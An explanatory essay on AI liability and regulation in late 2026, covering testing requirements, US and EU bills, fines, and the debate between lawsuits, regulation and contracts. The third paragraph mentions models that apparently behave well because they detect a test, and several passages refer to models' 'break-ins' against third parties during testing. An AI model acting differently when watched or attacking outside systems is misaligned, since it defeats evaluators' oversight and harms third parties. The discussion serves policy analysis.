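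For example, suppose a new model has a 9% chance of doing $100 billion of harm and a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion. The average harm is $59 billion. The $800 billion developer would pay for all of the smaller disaster but less than a sixth of the larger one, so it expects to pay $17 billion, or 29% of the average harm.

Now suppose the law requires a test that catches 95% of the models that would cause the larger disaster, and forbids releasing the ones it catches. The average harm falls to $11.5 billion, of which the developer expects to pay $9.4 billion, or 82%. Testing removes most of the harm that the developer couldn't have paid for, and liability gives the developer a reason to prevent the rest.

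This approach depends on how well the test detects dangerous models. If it caught only half of the most dangerous models, the developer would expect to pay 38% of the remaining harm. The UK AI Security Institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its replayed scenario, but their outputs also included more remarks that they were being tested. A model that behaves well because it detects a test could pass and still be dangerous.

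### The law in late 2026

American law already lets victims sue a careless AI developer, but few courts have ruled on general-purpose models. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities and that most courts don't treat software as a product. Congress is considering several changes, but none had become law by early December 2026.

The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which seems to describe the break-ins exactly. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the commerce secretary to block a dangerous model. Its sponsors promised civil penalties and mandatory incident reporting, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,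 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. Liability would still be limited to what the developer could pay, so the power to block models matters more for the worst disasters.

Other federal drafts are narrower:

- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
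- A Senate draft would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).
- The Trump America AI Act would make developers and the businesses that deploy AI responsible for preventing foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)).

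State lawmakers have proposed both increasing and limiting developers' liability. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have increased developers' liability for careless handling of catastrophic risks, but the governor vetoed it. *SB3444*, filed in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would instead shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

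A shield like that could leave a developer with a valuable business after a catastrophe, so its owners would have less reason to prevent one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues against any blanket shield, because liability for severe harm gives a developer's other obligations their force.

The European Union abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, but the break-ins have revived calls for a new one. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over who should be responsible when a model causes harm before its release. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act doesn't cover pre-release tests because it exempts research, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026).

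Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). If Anthropic's sales continued for a year at their third-quarter rate, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion, or roughly 0.1% of the company's value.

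The fine is another truncated payoff, because it is the same for a $10 billion disaster as for a $5 trillion one. It can still enforce a rule. In the example of the $4.1 billion safety requirement, a $2 billion fine would make the owners comply if they thought they had at least a 56% chance of having to pay it. It would be much less effective at enforcing a rule that delayed a release. If the delay would cost a developer $20 billion, the developer would do better to release the model and pay the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which is probably the greater threat to a large developer.

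### The case for relying mainly on regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues think that if governments had to choose between regulation and lawsuits, they should probably choose regulation. A company can't pay more than it has, lawsuits can take years, and most end in settlements that set no precedent. Liability also leaves each company to judge its own risk, so the companies most eager to release models may be those that wrongly think their models are safe, whereas a rule applies whatever a company believes. In September 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups made a similar case to the Senate, asking for binding standards and independent audits in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation signed (ARI, 2026).

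Weil answers that a jury needs to estimate how dangerous a system was, while a regulator also has to know what would make it safer. The leading developers don't fully know that, and Weil doubts that Congress knows better. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the developers, who have the most expertise.

His objection has some force. If a regulator made the $800 billion developer spend $4.1 billion but half of that went on useless measures, the remaining risk would be about 0.13%, no lower than the owners would have achieved by themselves for half the money. But Weil's answer doesn't help with a disaster that gives no warning, or with a developer that doesn't believe in the danger. He relies on compulsory insurance for the second problem, but insurers can't cover enough of the harm to make much difference to the richest developers.

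Both sides accept that regulation and liability can support each other. Courts treat a broken safety rule as strong evidence of carelessness, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to do more than the rules require. Weil's main condition is that any new law state clearly that it doesn't replace the right to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues are also wary of shielding every company that follows the rules from liability, because companies would then have little reason to look for better precautions.

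### Dean Ball's case for contracts

Dean Ball, the policy writer whose $5 trillion cyberattack scenario the running example uses, fears that lawsuits will hold AI back. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he notes that software companies have long avoided most liability through the contracts their customers accept, and argues that this helped make software so innovative. He expects courts to weaken that protection for AI, so he proposes a replacement.

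A developer and a business customer would agree in advance who would pay for which kinds of harm. AI systems could negotiate the terms, which would depend on how dangerous the work is. A florist might get generous protection from the developer, and a hospital much less. Developers that took part would be shielded from lawsuits. Lawmakers could set minimum terms and require developers to publish basic information about their models.

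This could work well between companies that can estimate a risk and bargain over it. Customers would know in advance what they would receive, instead of depending on an unpredictable jury. But one of Ball's readers objected that the hardest question in AI liability concerns injured people who have no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for these people, but they would have no part in the negotiation, and neither side would have much reason to be generous to them. They would be in the same position as the farmers next to Tarn Chemicals, except that they might also lose the right to sue.

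Ball accepts that his system probably wouldn't cover catastrophes. He thinks managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses, so liability does little to prevent them. For those risks, he suggests collective insurance like the nuclear industry's, or technical standards limited to preventing catastrophes. He still sees some role for the courts. The draft statute in Ball (2025), *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, aims to "clarify and reinforce the common law," the judge-made rules under which victims of carelessness already sue.
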